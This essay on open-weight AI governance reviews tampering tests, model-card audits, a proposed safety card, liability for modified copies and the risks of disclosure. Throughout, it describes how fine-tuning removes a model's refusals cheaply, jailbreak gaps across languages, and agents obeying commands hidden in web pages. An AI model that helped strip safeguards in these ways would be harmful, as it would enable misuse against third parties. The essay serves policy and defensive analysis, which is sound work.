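People can do more with a published model over time, even though its weights stay the same. Researchers find better ways to fine-tune, computing time gets cheaper, and someone may publish data that an earlier attacker would have had to collect. Better software around a model can also make up for its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss often failed at hacking because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. Later software for running agents might correct some of those faults.

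In the earlier example, the testers got a modified model to solve 50% of the dangerous tasks. Suppose another team reaches 65% a year later. The statement "at least 50%, as of last year" is still true, but "about 50%" is now wrong, and "no more than 50%" was never justified.

The risk the model adds may fall even as the harm it can do grows. Suppose that at release the best other open-weight model could solve 45% of the same tasks after modification, so the new one added 5 points. A year later, a newer open-weight model reaches 80%. The older model can now do more harm than its developer reported, but it adds nothing to what attackers could do with the newer one. The developer would report that the risk had disappeared after updating only the comparison, or that it had grown after updating only the ability test, so both results need a current date.

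Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, later training, design, tools and agent abilities, or form of release. The developer makes most of these changes itself. A new attack invented by outsiders can make a statement out of date just as easily, so it should also lead to a new test. Developers can use what they learn to protect their next model, but methods such as the one in *DETER* work during training and can't protect copies that people already have.

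One advantage of open weights is that outsiders can apply a new method to the original files even years later. Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software, so others can add new attacks and run them on old models. A university could afford to do this for most of the attacks they studied. Few outsiders could repeat a study with a budget in the millions, so readers will often have to rely on the developer's original result for the most demanding tests. If the developer also gives a date for its next test, readers will know how long it expects that result to hold.

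## What developers publish when they have a choice

OpenAI published its tests of modified gpt-oss copies although no law required it to. Audits of open releases from 2025 and 2026 show that nearly every popular model comes with a model card, but very few developers report what their model can do after tampering. If most did, there would be little reason to make such disclosure compulsory.

### Tampering tests are rare

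Casper and colleagues compared the documents for ten widely used model families. They ranked organisations by Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October 2025, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and took the most popular one from each. They looked for five kinds of safeguard: removing harmful material from the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and methods for tracing copies. For each safeguard, they recorded whether the developer had written nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a section or separate paper.

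Of the 50 possible entries, 43 are "no mention". Six developers described safety-related work on their training data. The shortest descriptions, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, were one to three sentences long, and the longest, for IBM's Granite 3.3, was a full section. Some developers described this work only for the later stages of training, although filtering the original data seems to survive tampering better. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests. No developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards, and the documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.5 and two other models mentioned none of the five.

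Casper and colleagues also checked several image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The developers of FLUX and Wan briefly mentioned safety-related data curation, but no developer mentioned any other safeguard. Developers of image generators have the least excuse for writing so little, because the evidence of actual harm from open models is strongest for that type of model.

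A larger and more recent review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It covered developers' evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practice, designed largely for closed models, misses risks specific to open ones, and they propose approaches to evaluate them. Only one family fulfilled all four approaches used in the review, and most fulfilled none. But the paper came out in May 2026, after all 37 releases, so few if any developers could have set out to meet its criteria. Casper is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

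Developers may also have used techniques that they don't mention, as Casper and colleagues stress. They did not intend their comparison as a scorecard, and they left out safeguards that users can switch off, such as the separate filter models that Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish. They suggest that the gaps may exist because developers rarely use these techniques, use them without writing about them, or lack methods that work. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, since no defence in TamperBench withstood every attack while leaving the model useful. It is less convincing for tampering tests, which OpenAI ran with ordinary training methods.

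Whether a developer skipped a test or ran it without reporting it matters when judging the developer's conduct, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to use the model, because they can't rely on an unreported test.

Some developers have gone further since Casper and colleagues chose their sample. Examples are Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy. But no law requires DeepSeek to put that policy back on its website.

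### What a count of keywords can show

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) covered many more models in less depth. They collected the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and checked what each included.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
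| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

In the last figure, Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, count as having no usage policy. Alibaba does have one for them, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share with a policy to 40.4%. Leaving it out is reasonable, because a person who downloads Qwen would probably never see the policy, and courts may not enforce terms that users had no notice of.

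Chae and colleagues measured how much the cards cover by searching them for keywords in twelve risk categories from guidance by NIST, the US standards institute. They found at least one keyword on information security in 288 cards, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and on harmful bias in 183.

These counts probably overstate how many cards discuss each risk. The keywords for weapons include any word that begins with "capabilit", and "capabilities" is also a keyword for information security. A card that merely advertises a model's "coding capabilities" therefore counts toward both categories. "Synthetic" is a keyword for abusive content, but developers often use the word for training data written by another model.

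Even a relevant keyword says little about quality. Consider two invented sentences:

- "The model may produce hate speech, misinformation and bias."
- "After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the model answered 94 of 100 requests for malware."

The first has keywords in three categories but would fit almost any language model. The second has a keyword in only one, but describes a test and its result. A developer who puts the test results in a separate report and links to it might score zero. Chae and colleagues recognise the underlying problem, complaining that many safety sections give broad warnings without describing the tests, the failures or the kinds of attack that defeated the safeguards.

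Their keyword count is more useful for comparing developers' habits. Meta's and Google's cards contain many of the keywords and Qwen's contain few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of keywords. If downloaders strongly preferred well-documented models, the more popular models should have had fuller cards, so developers seem to be under little commercial pressure to write more. The evidence is limited because all 500 models are popular, which leaves out the thousands that few people use, and because the count measures vocabulary more than substance.

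Judging a report's substance requires reading it closely. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. It noticed that the results had passed the relevant baselines on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI's rating of the model could depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. METR therefore recommended extra checks on that test. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR concluded that the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent.

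Few models will get a review like that, but a detailed checklist can help other readers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop one for reports on chemical and biological tests. Readers check, for example, whether the developer gives the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the margin of error and a comparison with human performance. The developer should also explain what result would have changed its conclusion and say whether the people interpreting the results disagreed. The checklist measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test.

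### Open and closed developers compared

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies rather than individual documents. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a company's main model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects after release.

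The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects stricter indicators, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

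Five of the 13 companies had an open-weight model as their main model. Their published scores average about 50 points, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers, and they also did better in each of the three groups of indicators. Much of this lead comes from one company, which weakens it as evidence that openness and transparency go together. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and without it the average for open developers drops to about 39. AI21 Labs scored 66, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30.

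Openness may not be the main reason for IBM's and AI21's scores either. Both sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, a closed developer that also finished in the top three. Business customers may demand more documentation than consumers do. The open developers also have a small advantage because publishing the weights is one of the 100 indicators.

Voluntary practice can change quickly. Meta had the highest score in the first Index, in 2023, but lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025. It published the weights of Llama 4 but no technical report (Stanford University, 2025). Mistral lost 37 points, although it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories as a group scored only slightly higher than other companies.

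The Index has limits similar to those of the other audits. Companies that wrote their own reports for it scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which might have scored higher if they had cooperated. The total also combines very different subjects. A company can gain points for disclosing its water use or its organisation chart, but no indicator specifically covers tests after tampering. IBM could therefore score 95 even though Casper and colleagues found that the Granite 3.3 documents do not mention such tests.

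### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues propose a nine-section safety card for models that strangers will modify and pass on. Developers would publish it on the download page, alongside a use policy and a licence written for AI models.

| Section | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| 0. Scope and purpose | A statement that the card describes the model at release and does not guarantee safe use |
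| 1. Identity and deployment | Name, version, size, range of training compute, access to tools, intended and discouraged uses, and assumptions such as "no monitoring" |
| 2. Heritage | The base model, any merging, other models whose output helped train this one, synthetic data, and the sources and copyright status of the data |
| 3. Safety training | Each stage used, whether people or AI models gave the feedback, and who tried to break the safeguards |
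| 4. Observed behaviour | Responses to direct requests, rephrasing, role-play and jailbreaks; medical, legal, self-harm and child-safety cases; bias; and how easily fine-tuning defeats the safeguards |
| 5. Test scores (optional) | Safety benchmarks, results, comparisons and whether others can repeat them |
| 6. Limitations and gaps | Known failures and anything not tested |
| 7. Notice for derivatives | A warning that the results apply only to this release, with instructions to test again and update the card after changes |
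| 8. Related documents | Links to the use policy, licence and technical report, and whether they agree; a contact for safety concerns and a date for the next review |

Suppose a small company publishes Heron, an invented coding model made by fine-tuning another open-weight model. It could fill in two of the fields like this:

- **Upstream influence (section 2):** "Osprey 2, a closed model from another company, wrote about 40% of our fine-tuning examples. They shaped Heron's coding, style and refusals. We do not know how Osprey's developer trained it to refuse requests."
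- **Bypass testing (section 4):** "We fine-tuned Heron on 500 harmful examples. This took three hours on one rented chip and cost $12. Heron then answered 94 of 100 harmful requests, up from 6. We did not test merging or compression."

If someone later discovers that Osprey 2 writes code with a particular security flaw, Heron's users will know to look for the same flaw. Developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs, and Chae and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of current cards. A bank that adapts Heron can learn from the entry on bypass testing not to rely on the model's refusals. Neither entry would take long to write once the company had done the work.

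The card requires the developer to report how easily someone can defeat the safeguards, but it has no specific field for what the modified model could then do in biology or hacking. Chae and colleagues make test scores optional because they think a model's origins matter more. That makes sense for a small derivative like Heron, but the developer of a model close to the frontier should have to report such abilities.

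Many of the other fields are checkboxes, such as "Resists role-play jailbreaks", which a developer could tick after trying a few weak prompts. TamperBench showed that weak attacks can be misleading. Chae and colleagues admit that developers have reasons to present their models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. The card would be more reliable if each tick came with a description of the strongest attack tried.

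### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The audits give supporters of a legal duty a case for requiring developers to report tampering tests. Hardly any developers report them now, so the requirement would change a great deal. A law that only required model cards would change almost nothing, because developers already publish them. A compulsory safety section would add little for the three quarters of popular models that already have something similar. The EU AI Act does not make developers publish the results of tampering tests, and the thresholds in California and New York exclude most open-weight models.

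Commercial pressure seems unlikely to close the gap by itself. The most downloaded models are not the best documented, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the subjects where it is weakest. They attribute the range of scores, from 14 to 95, mostly to how much each company cares about transparency. The public therefore depends on companies' priorities, which can change, as Meta's seem to have.

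One can also reasonably argue that the standards are too new to write into law. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers have no widely used standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, and they call their own checklist "version 1" because they expect to revise it. Casper and colleagues write that nobody has established standard procedures for tampering tests. On this reading, only one of 37 model families passed because the criteria are ahead of current practice, and the result is weak evidence of negligence. If a law required today's tests, developers could have to spend money on poor ones, and they might then train their models to pass them.

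The same objection is partly about burden. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that evaluations should provide meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. Chae and colleagues also discuss consumer-law research that found compulsory notices, such as nutrition labels and privacy statements, often fail to inform people. They reply that model card readers have more technical skill. This is true of most companies that adapt a model, but less so of someone who runs a small model on a home computer. Chae and colleagues prefer self-regulation, partly because they fear that a lack of voluntary measures will lead to heavier rules.

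The standards are new, which is a good reason not to fix a particular test or pass mark in law, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to state which tests they ran, how they ran them and which they skipped. "We did not test modified copies" would be an acceptable answer, and a group of any size could give it. Under such a rule, Casper and colleagues would have found a yes or no on tampering tests for all ten model families, instead of finding nine with no mention of the tests. Lawmakers could leave the detailed methods to a code or checklist that experts revise every year or two, and require actual tests only for the most capable models.

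The rule would also have to require publication. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice relies largely on private disclosure, but people who download the weights need the results too.

Hugging Face could introduce a similar requirement without waiting for a law. Its standard template for model cards already has a section on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it empty. The site could refuse to list a large new model until its developer fills in that section, including a line on tampering tests. Some developers might upload their models elsewhere, though they would lose the site's large audience.

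## Who answers for a modified copy

Even a complete model card describes only the files its developer published. Other people then fine-tune, compress or merge the model and upload the result. They can leave out the card, change the licence or alter the model so that the original test results no longer apply. A copy that harms someone may be several modifications removed from the original, and it is not yet clear in law who is responsible for it.

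### Following one model

Partnership on AI describes a chain of people behind an open model, including providers, adapters and hosting services. Suppose a developer publishes a language model called Tern, with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache licence. In the model card, the developer says that anyone can remove Tern's refusals for a few dollars and advises against using it to make decisions about jobs. A two-person firm fine-tunes Tern on 50,000 job applications and uploads the result to Hugging Face as Tern-Recruit. A software company downloads Tern-Recruit, uses it to build a tool that ranks applicants, and sells the tool to employers.

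| Who | What they should pass on | What they could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of Tern | Licence, copyright notice, test results before and after tampering, discouraged uses | The accuracy of its tests and warnings, and faults in the original weights |
| Fine-tuner | All of the above, with the new training data, the changes and fresh tests | Changes in behaviour that its training caused |
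| Hosting platform | The link from Tern-Recruit back to Tern, and any later warning | The records it controls, and its response to reports |
| Software company | Limits and known errors to employers, and complaints back to the fine-tuner and developer | Whether the model is fit for ranking applicants |

The fine-tuner is in the best position to notice new faults because it has both versions and knows what data it added. *SafeTune* (2026) presents software for fine-tuners to find and repair safeguards that fine-tuning has weakened. It is still unclear whether the software's repair advice works on someone else's model when the training records are missing. If the fine-tuner passes on no records, the software company may therefore be unable to repair Tern-Recruit even if it finds a fault.

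The software company also has little contractual protection. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, warns that companies running open weights themselves may not get the indemnity, a promise to cover legal losses, that hosted services often provide. It advises them to check where modified weights came from and which licences apply. In practice, an employer with a complaint would turn to the software company, which may have no one to pass the claim to.

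### What disappears along the way

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measured how often licences and copyright notices are preserved from dataset to model to application. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one like and the models those were built from, and linked them to the training datasets their makers had declared. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for Python programs that load one of these models by name. This gave them 124,278 complete chains.

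Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Jewitt and colleagues looked for both in the chains where every part carried a permissive label. Only 4.2% of the 4,077 models came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. Large organisations were no more careful, with both present in only seven of the 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample. Of the 2,104 applications linked to models with a proper notice, only 121 (5.75%) kept it.

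That last figure probably overstates the number of breaches. A program that loads a model by name may download it from Hugging Face when it runs and so contain no copy of the weights, and the licences require a notice only with copies. The audit also covers a small and unusual part of the site, since only 7.1% of all models there come with named training datasets and 29.6% with a named base model.

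People who drop a short copyright notice that the licence tells them to keep are unlikely to preserve a long list of a model's limitations that they have no duty to pass on. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application removed restrictive terms by switching to a permissive licence.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tracked restrictions on use, which are closer to safety information. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted about a million links between models and their direct derivatives. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful or unethical uses and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. A program classified the licences. In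 a comparison with human judgements, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those that existed.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, a rate that would leave about 12% after four steps. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants with enough public evidence for an outsider to judge which restrictions applied. This share was 26% after six steps and 9% after seven, so they put the "governance horizon", the depth at which it falls below 20%, at seven steps.

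The records are less reliable than their name suggests. An outsider could judge the terms for only 38% of the models one step from the original. A regulator would therefore have a poor chance of finding out what terms apply to Tern-Recruit, which is a direct derivative. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell again.

Xu and colleagues compared these models with Python software packages, which list the other packages they depend on in machine-readable form. Strict licence terms in the packages did not show the same steady fade with distance as in the models. The comparison used a different measure, so it can't show how much explicit links would help, but it suggests that open sharing doesn't inevitably destroy this information.

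### What platforms can enforce

Hugging Face could prevent some of these losses when people upload a model. It already asks for a licence file in its licence policy, but Jewitt and colleagues report that it doesn't enforce this. They suspect that design differences between Hugging Face and GitHub explain part of the gap between models and applications. GitHub shows visitors a list of files, where a missing licence is easy to notice, while Hugging Face shows them the model card and a licence label.

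Xu and colleagues used their data to estimate the effect of two stricter policies. In the first, the platform fills in a missing licence from the parent model. This hardly changed the horizon unless the platform enforced it almost everywhere, because many model families begin with an upload that states no terms, so later models have no licence to inherit. In the second, uploaders must declare terms even for the first model in a family, and moderate enforcement was enough to extend the horizon. If Hugging Face can adopt only one new rule, compulsory declaration looks like the better choice.

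Staff could not check the declarations by hand. At ten minutes each, reviewing 2.1 million models would take about 357,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 200 people. But software can reject an upload that names no parent, copy the parent's warnings onto the new page and notify the makers of derivatives when someone reports a flaw in the original. The platform can also make people accept terms before they download, as the Apertus team does, and take down a model after a complaint.

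An uploader can still lie about a model's parent or about which tests they ran. Someone who has accepted the terms can upload the files elsewhere without those terms. The platform has no more control over private copies than the developer does.

The law mostly gives platforms a secondary role. The EU AI Act's duties for providers fall on the developer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site is generally liable for users' illegal material only if it knows about the material and fails to act. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, criticises laws written as if one company developed a product, distributed it and controlled its use. Open-source developers in California recently persuaded lawmakers to correct several such mistakes, but Slater warns that this takes technical and legal expertise.

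### Whether a use policy binds anyone

Only about a fifth of popular models have an acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues give several reasons why such a policy may be unenforceable even if the warnings and restrictions reach the person running the copy.

One problem is that the licence may already permit what the policy forbids. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licences that exclude particular fields of use, so standard licences such as MIT and Apache contain no such limits. Apache gives everyone broad rights to use the work, and its conditions for passing the work on don't include obeying a separate policy. If Tern's developer published a policy against use in hiring alongside its Apache licence, the software company could reply that the licence let it use the model for anything. Alibaba has this problem with many of its Qwen models, which combine a permissive licence with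 a usage policy on another website.

A developer can avoid the conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. *SafeTune* also does this, and accepts that its licence, which bans uses that weaken a deployed model's safety, is therefore not open source.

Another difficulty is that a policy works as a contract, and a contract normally binds only people who accepted it. American courts are sceptical of terms that a website only links to. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software without scrolling down to the terms below the download button, and an appeals court held that they had not agreed to them. A policy linked from a model card is in much the same position, and one that the card doesn't mention is in a weaker position. Even if the fine-tuner clicked "I agree" when it downloaded the original, the software company did not, because it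 got Tern-Recruit from a different page.

Copyright could fill this gap because it also binds people who never agreed to the licence. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, so the owner can sue a person who ignores the licence conditions. An American appeals court confirmed this for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), and in 2024 a French court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaking an open-source licence.

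Copyright may not protect weights. The law requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. Courts do protect source code, which people write. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent on weights but think protection unlikely. If they are right, a developer could enforce its restrictions only against people who had accepted them.

Jewitt and colleagues worry that anyone who reuses a model without its licence text may be infringing copyright. If the weights have no copyright, that risk largely disappears, along with the developer's power over later users. Even an enforceable use policy would achieve little if nobody noticed violations, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or stop them. A developer that knows of a serious danger should therefore not rely on its use policy to contain it.

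### When the modifier becomes the provider

EU law can transfer some duties to the person who changed the model. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which normally means it took more than a third of the original training compute. According to the European Commission, the new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

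According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a small company that doesn't know how much compute the original model took can use a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's amendments to the Act, lists no change to this rule.

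Tern shows how high the threshold is. If its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

so a modifier would need 6 × 10^23 to become the provider. If the 50,000 job applications come to 50 million tokens, the fine-tuner used about 9 × 10^18. It would have to do some 67,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Someone who only wanted to remove Tern's refusals would need even less compute than the fine-tuner did.

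Compute is thus a poor guide to how much danger a modification adds. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), it isn't the only criterion, so the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous change as significant even if it used little compute. The guidelines also leave unclear whether several smaller modifications by the same company add up. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises newer answers from the AI Office on how duties may shift with the degree of modification and with control over the resulting system. Until the Commission applies this to a real case, most fine-tuners can assume they are not providers.

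The software company can't assume the same, because separate rules cover finished AI systems. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk if employers rely mainly on its scores. Classification depends on the purpose stated in the seller's instructions and advertising. A seller that describes a system as suitable for almost anything, without excluding high-risk uses, takes on the high-risk duties. These duties will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Unlike someone harmed by an anonymous private copy, a person who feels the tool treated them unfairly will then at least have an identifiable company to complain about.

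### Shield or evidence

Suppose a criminal removes Tern's refusals and uses the model to write malware that shuts down a clinic. The criminal is responsible, but the clinic may never find him, and he may have no money. The developer is easy to find, and it stated in the model card that anyone could remove the refusals for a few dollars.

The developer would argue that it told the truth and that somebody else chose to commit a crime. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier act and the harm, and they rarely hold makers of general tools liable for crimes committed with them. If honest test results could be used against it, the developer might test less and describe the risks more vaguely next time.

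The clinic would answer that courts make an exception for crimes the defendant should have foreseen, and that the model card proves the developer did foresee this one. The clinic had never seen the card and could have done nothing about it anyway. MacCarthy similarly considers the risks of open models foreseeable even in ordinary use, and he wants companies to reduce them to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights.

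Both arguments are partly right, because the warning affects each claim differently. The warning would be a good defence against the software company, which read the advice about hiring and ignored it. In the clinic's claim, it is mainly evidence of what the developer knew. The clinic would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have done something else, such as filtering the training data or delaying the release, and that this would have prevented the attack. The clinic might well fail on the second point if the criminal could have used an equally capable open-weight model instead.

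Courts could limit the incentive to stay ignorant by asking what a careful developer would have known. Skipping a standard tampering test would then give a developer no more legal protection than running it and publishing a bad result.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, tends to favour the injured person. It treats software as a product, and its preamble states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A person who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product can be liable for the resulting defects. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a patient might have a claim where a clinic would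 not.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against simply closing access to open-weight models, recommends that commercial distributors be liable for a proportionate share of foreseeable harm. This would affect a company that makes money from its releases much more than a university group.

Another new EU rule holds both the maker of a harmful version and a careless supplier responsible. Since 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown, companies may not market AI systems meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They also may not market a system without reasonable measures to prevent such use. Telling users not to make these images would probably not be enough. The ban covers AI systems, but regulators have yet to show how they will apply it to model weights released on their own.

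Lawmakers could also regulate fine-tuners directly. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* warns that this would be difficult because fine-tuners are so numerous and varied, and that it could stifle innovation. It discusses two alternatives. Lawmakers could make the original developers reduce the risk of later modification, or they could clarify how ordinary liability law applies to people who modify models. For open weights, clarifying the law looks more promising, since the original developer has little control over what others do.

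Clearer law could include a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. In a submission to the US government, the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed one for open models based on certification and testing. A developer that tested modified copies properly and published the results would know its legal position and have a reason to disclose bad results. But the clinic would then bear the loss unless an insurer or a public fund covered it. The tests are also not yet good enough to certify that a modified copy will be harmless.

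### The Manhattan Institute's trade

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a different kind of safe harbour in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The safe harbour would protect AI companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, but not from lawsuits over misuse.

They start by observing that developers who want a model to download and modify increasingly choose a Chinese one. They attribute this partly to price, because any hosting company can offer an open-weight model and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American open releases are irregular, so developers can't plan around them. The leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, the training of a smaller model to copy a larger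 one.

Those laboratories also want to work together against theft and distillation but worry about breaking antitrust law. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers discuss security with their counterparts at other companies. Gupta, Fuller and Speer therefore suggest giving antitrust protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. A company like the hiring tool's seller could then plan its updates and would depend less on foreign suppliers.

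One objection to the trade is that nobody could withdraw the weights if the arrangement went badly, even though Congress could withdraw the antitrust protection. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators to pass models, since failing one would delay a release that customers were expecting.

An antitrust exemption also has risks. Felstead (2025) sees safety benefits in cooperation between laboratories, but lists limiting output, dividing markets and exchanging information among the possible problems. The largest companies could use an exemption to keep out competitors in the name of security. And if cooperation against theft makes everyone safer, it is odd to exclude a laboratory because it keeps its weights private.

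Gupta, Fuller and Speer can answer part of this because their plan withholds any model that fails the evaluation. Even Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). The trade would then depend mostly on who evaluates the models and whether they test copies that someone has tried to make dangerous. It would not help the clinic, which would have the same trouble recovering its losses if the malware had come from a modified copy of a scheduled American release.

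## When disclosure helps attackers

A developer that publishes its model's worst test results gives an honest account of the model to criminals as well as the public. If the developer reports that a downloadable model is good at breaking into networks, or that a certain kind of prompt defeats its refusals, some readers will use the information to decide which model to misuse and how. Nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded, so the information may stay useful to attackers for years.

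Suppose testers find that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English but only 55% in Swahili. A company building a Swahili chatbot for schools needs to know this so it can add a filter. But if the model's developer names the language, attackers will know which one to translate their requests into.

### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security researchers have long faced a similar conflict. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes the details later, once users can install a fix. OpenAI borrowed this idea in 2019 when it described its staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of the students who built a copy of GPT-2 used the same comparison to criticize OpenAI, because software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

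*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against copying computer security's disclosure habits. Publishing software flaws tends to help defenders, but for reasons that don't hold in every field. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives users limited protection.

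Door locks are a contrasting case. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to an office building or hotel could work out the master key to every door. The only complete fix was to replace each building's master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expected such findings to be made public.

An open-weight model is more like the locks. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer can be sure of removing a weakness only by retraining the model from scratch. No established channel delivers updates to downloaded copies, and an update may not work on a copy that its user has fine-tuned.

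Disclosing flaws the way software developers do still works for flaws that endanger the person running the model, such as a coding agent's tendency to obey commands hidden in web pages, because users who hear of the flaw can protect themselves. It doesn't suit flaws that endanger other people, because an attacker can keep using the old version after a fix is released.

### Who gains from a publication

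Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. For both groups, they ask who would have had the information anyway and who can use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on one, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves.

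Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model in a particular way. Fifty could find a working method themselves, 300 could follow a written account of one, and 900 could use a ready-made tool. Then

attackers helped = those who can use the publication − those who would have had the method anyway

so a written account helps 250 people and a tool helps 850. If one of the fifty has already shared a tool online, the written account helps almost nobody. Trained refusals are in roughly this position, since people already share models with the refusals removed. A developer might also argue that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set that argument aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

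Defenders may gain little from a publication even when they fully understand it. A design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

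They called their analysis preliminary, and it leaves out all the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth. They were also writing about research and models, which can give attackers new abilities. A risk report accompanies a model that attackers can download, so the report does harm only if attackers learn something from it that they could not easily learn from the weights.

### Warnings, scores and detailed accounts

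By this test, a general statement of limitations helps attackers very little. If a developer warns in the model card that people can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, attackers learn only what they would have assumed, but a business that was relying on the refusals learns something important. A list of what the developer did not test is nearly as safe, because it might suggest where to look for weaknesses but attackers would still have to find one.

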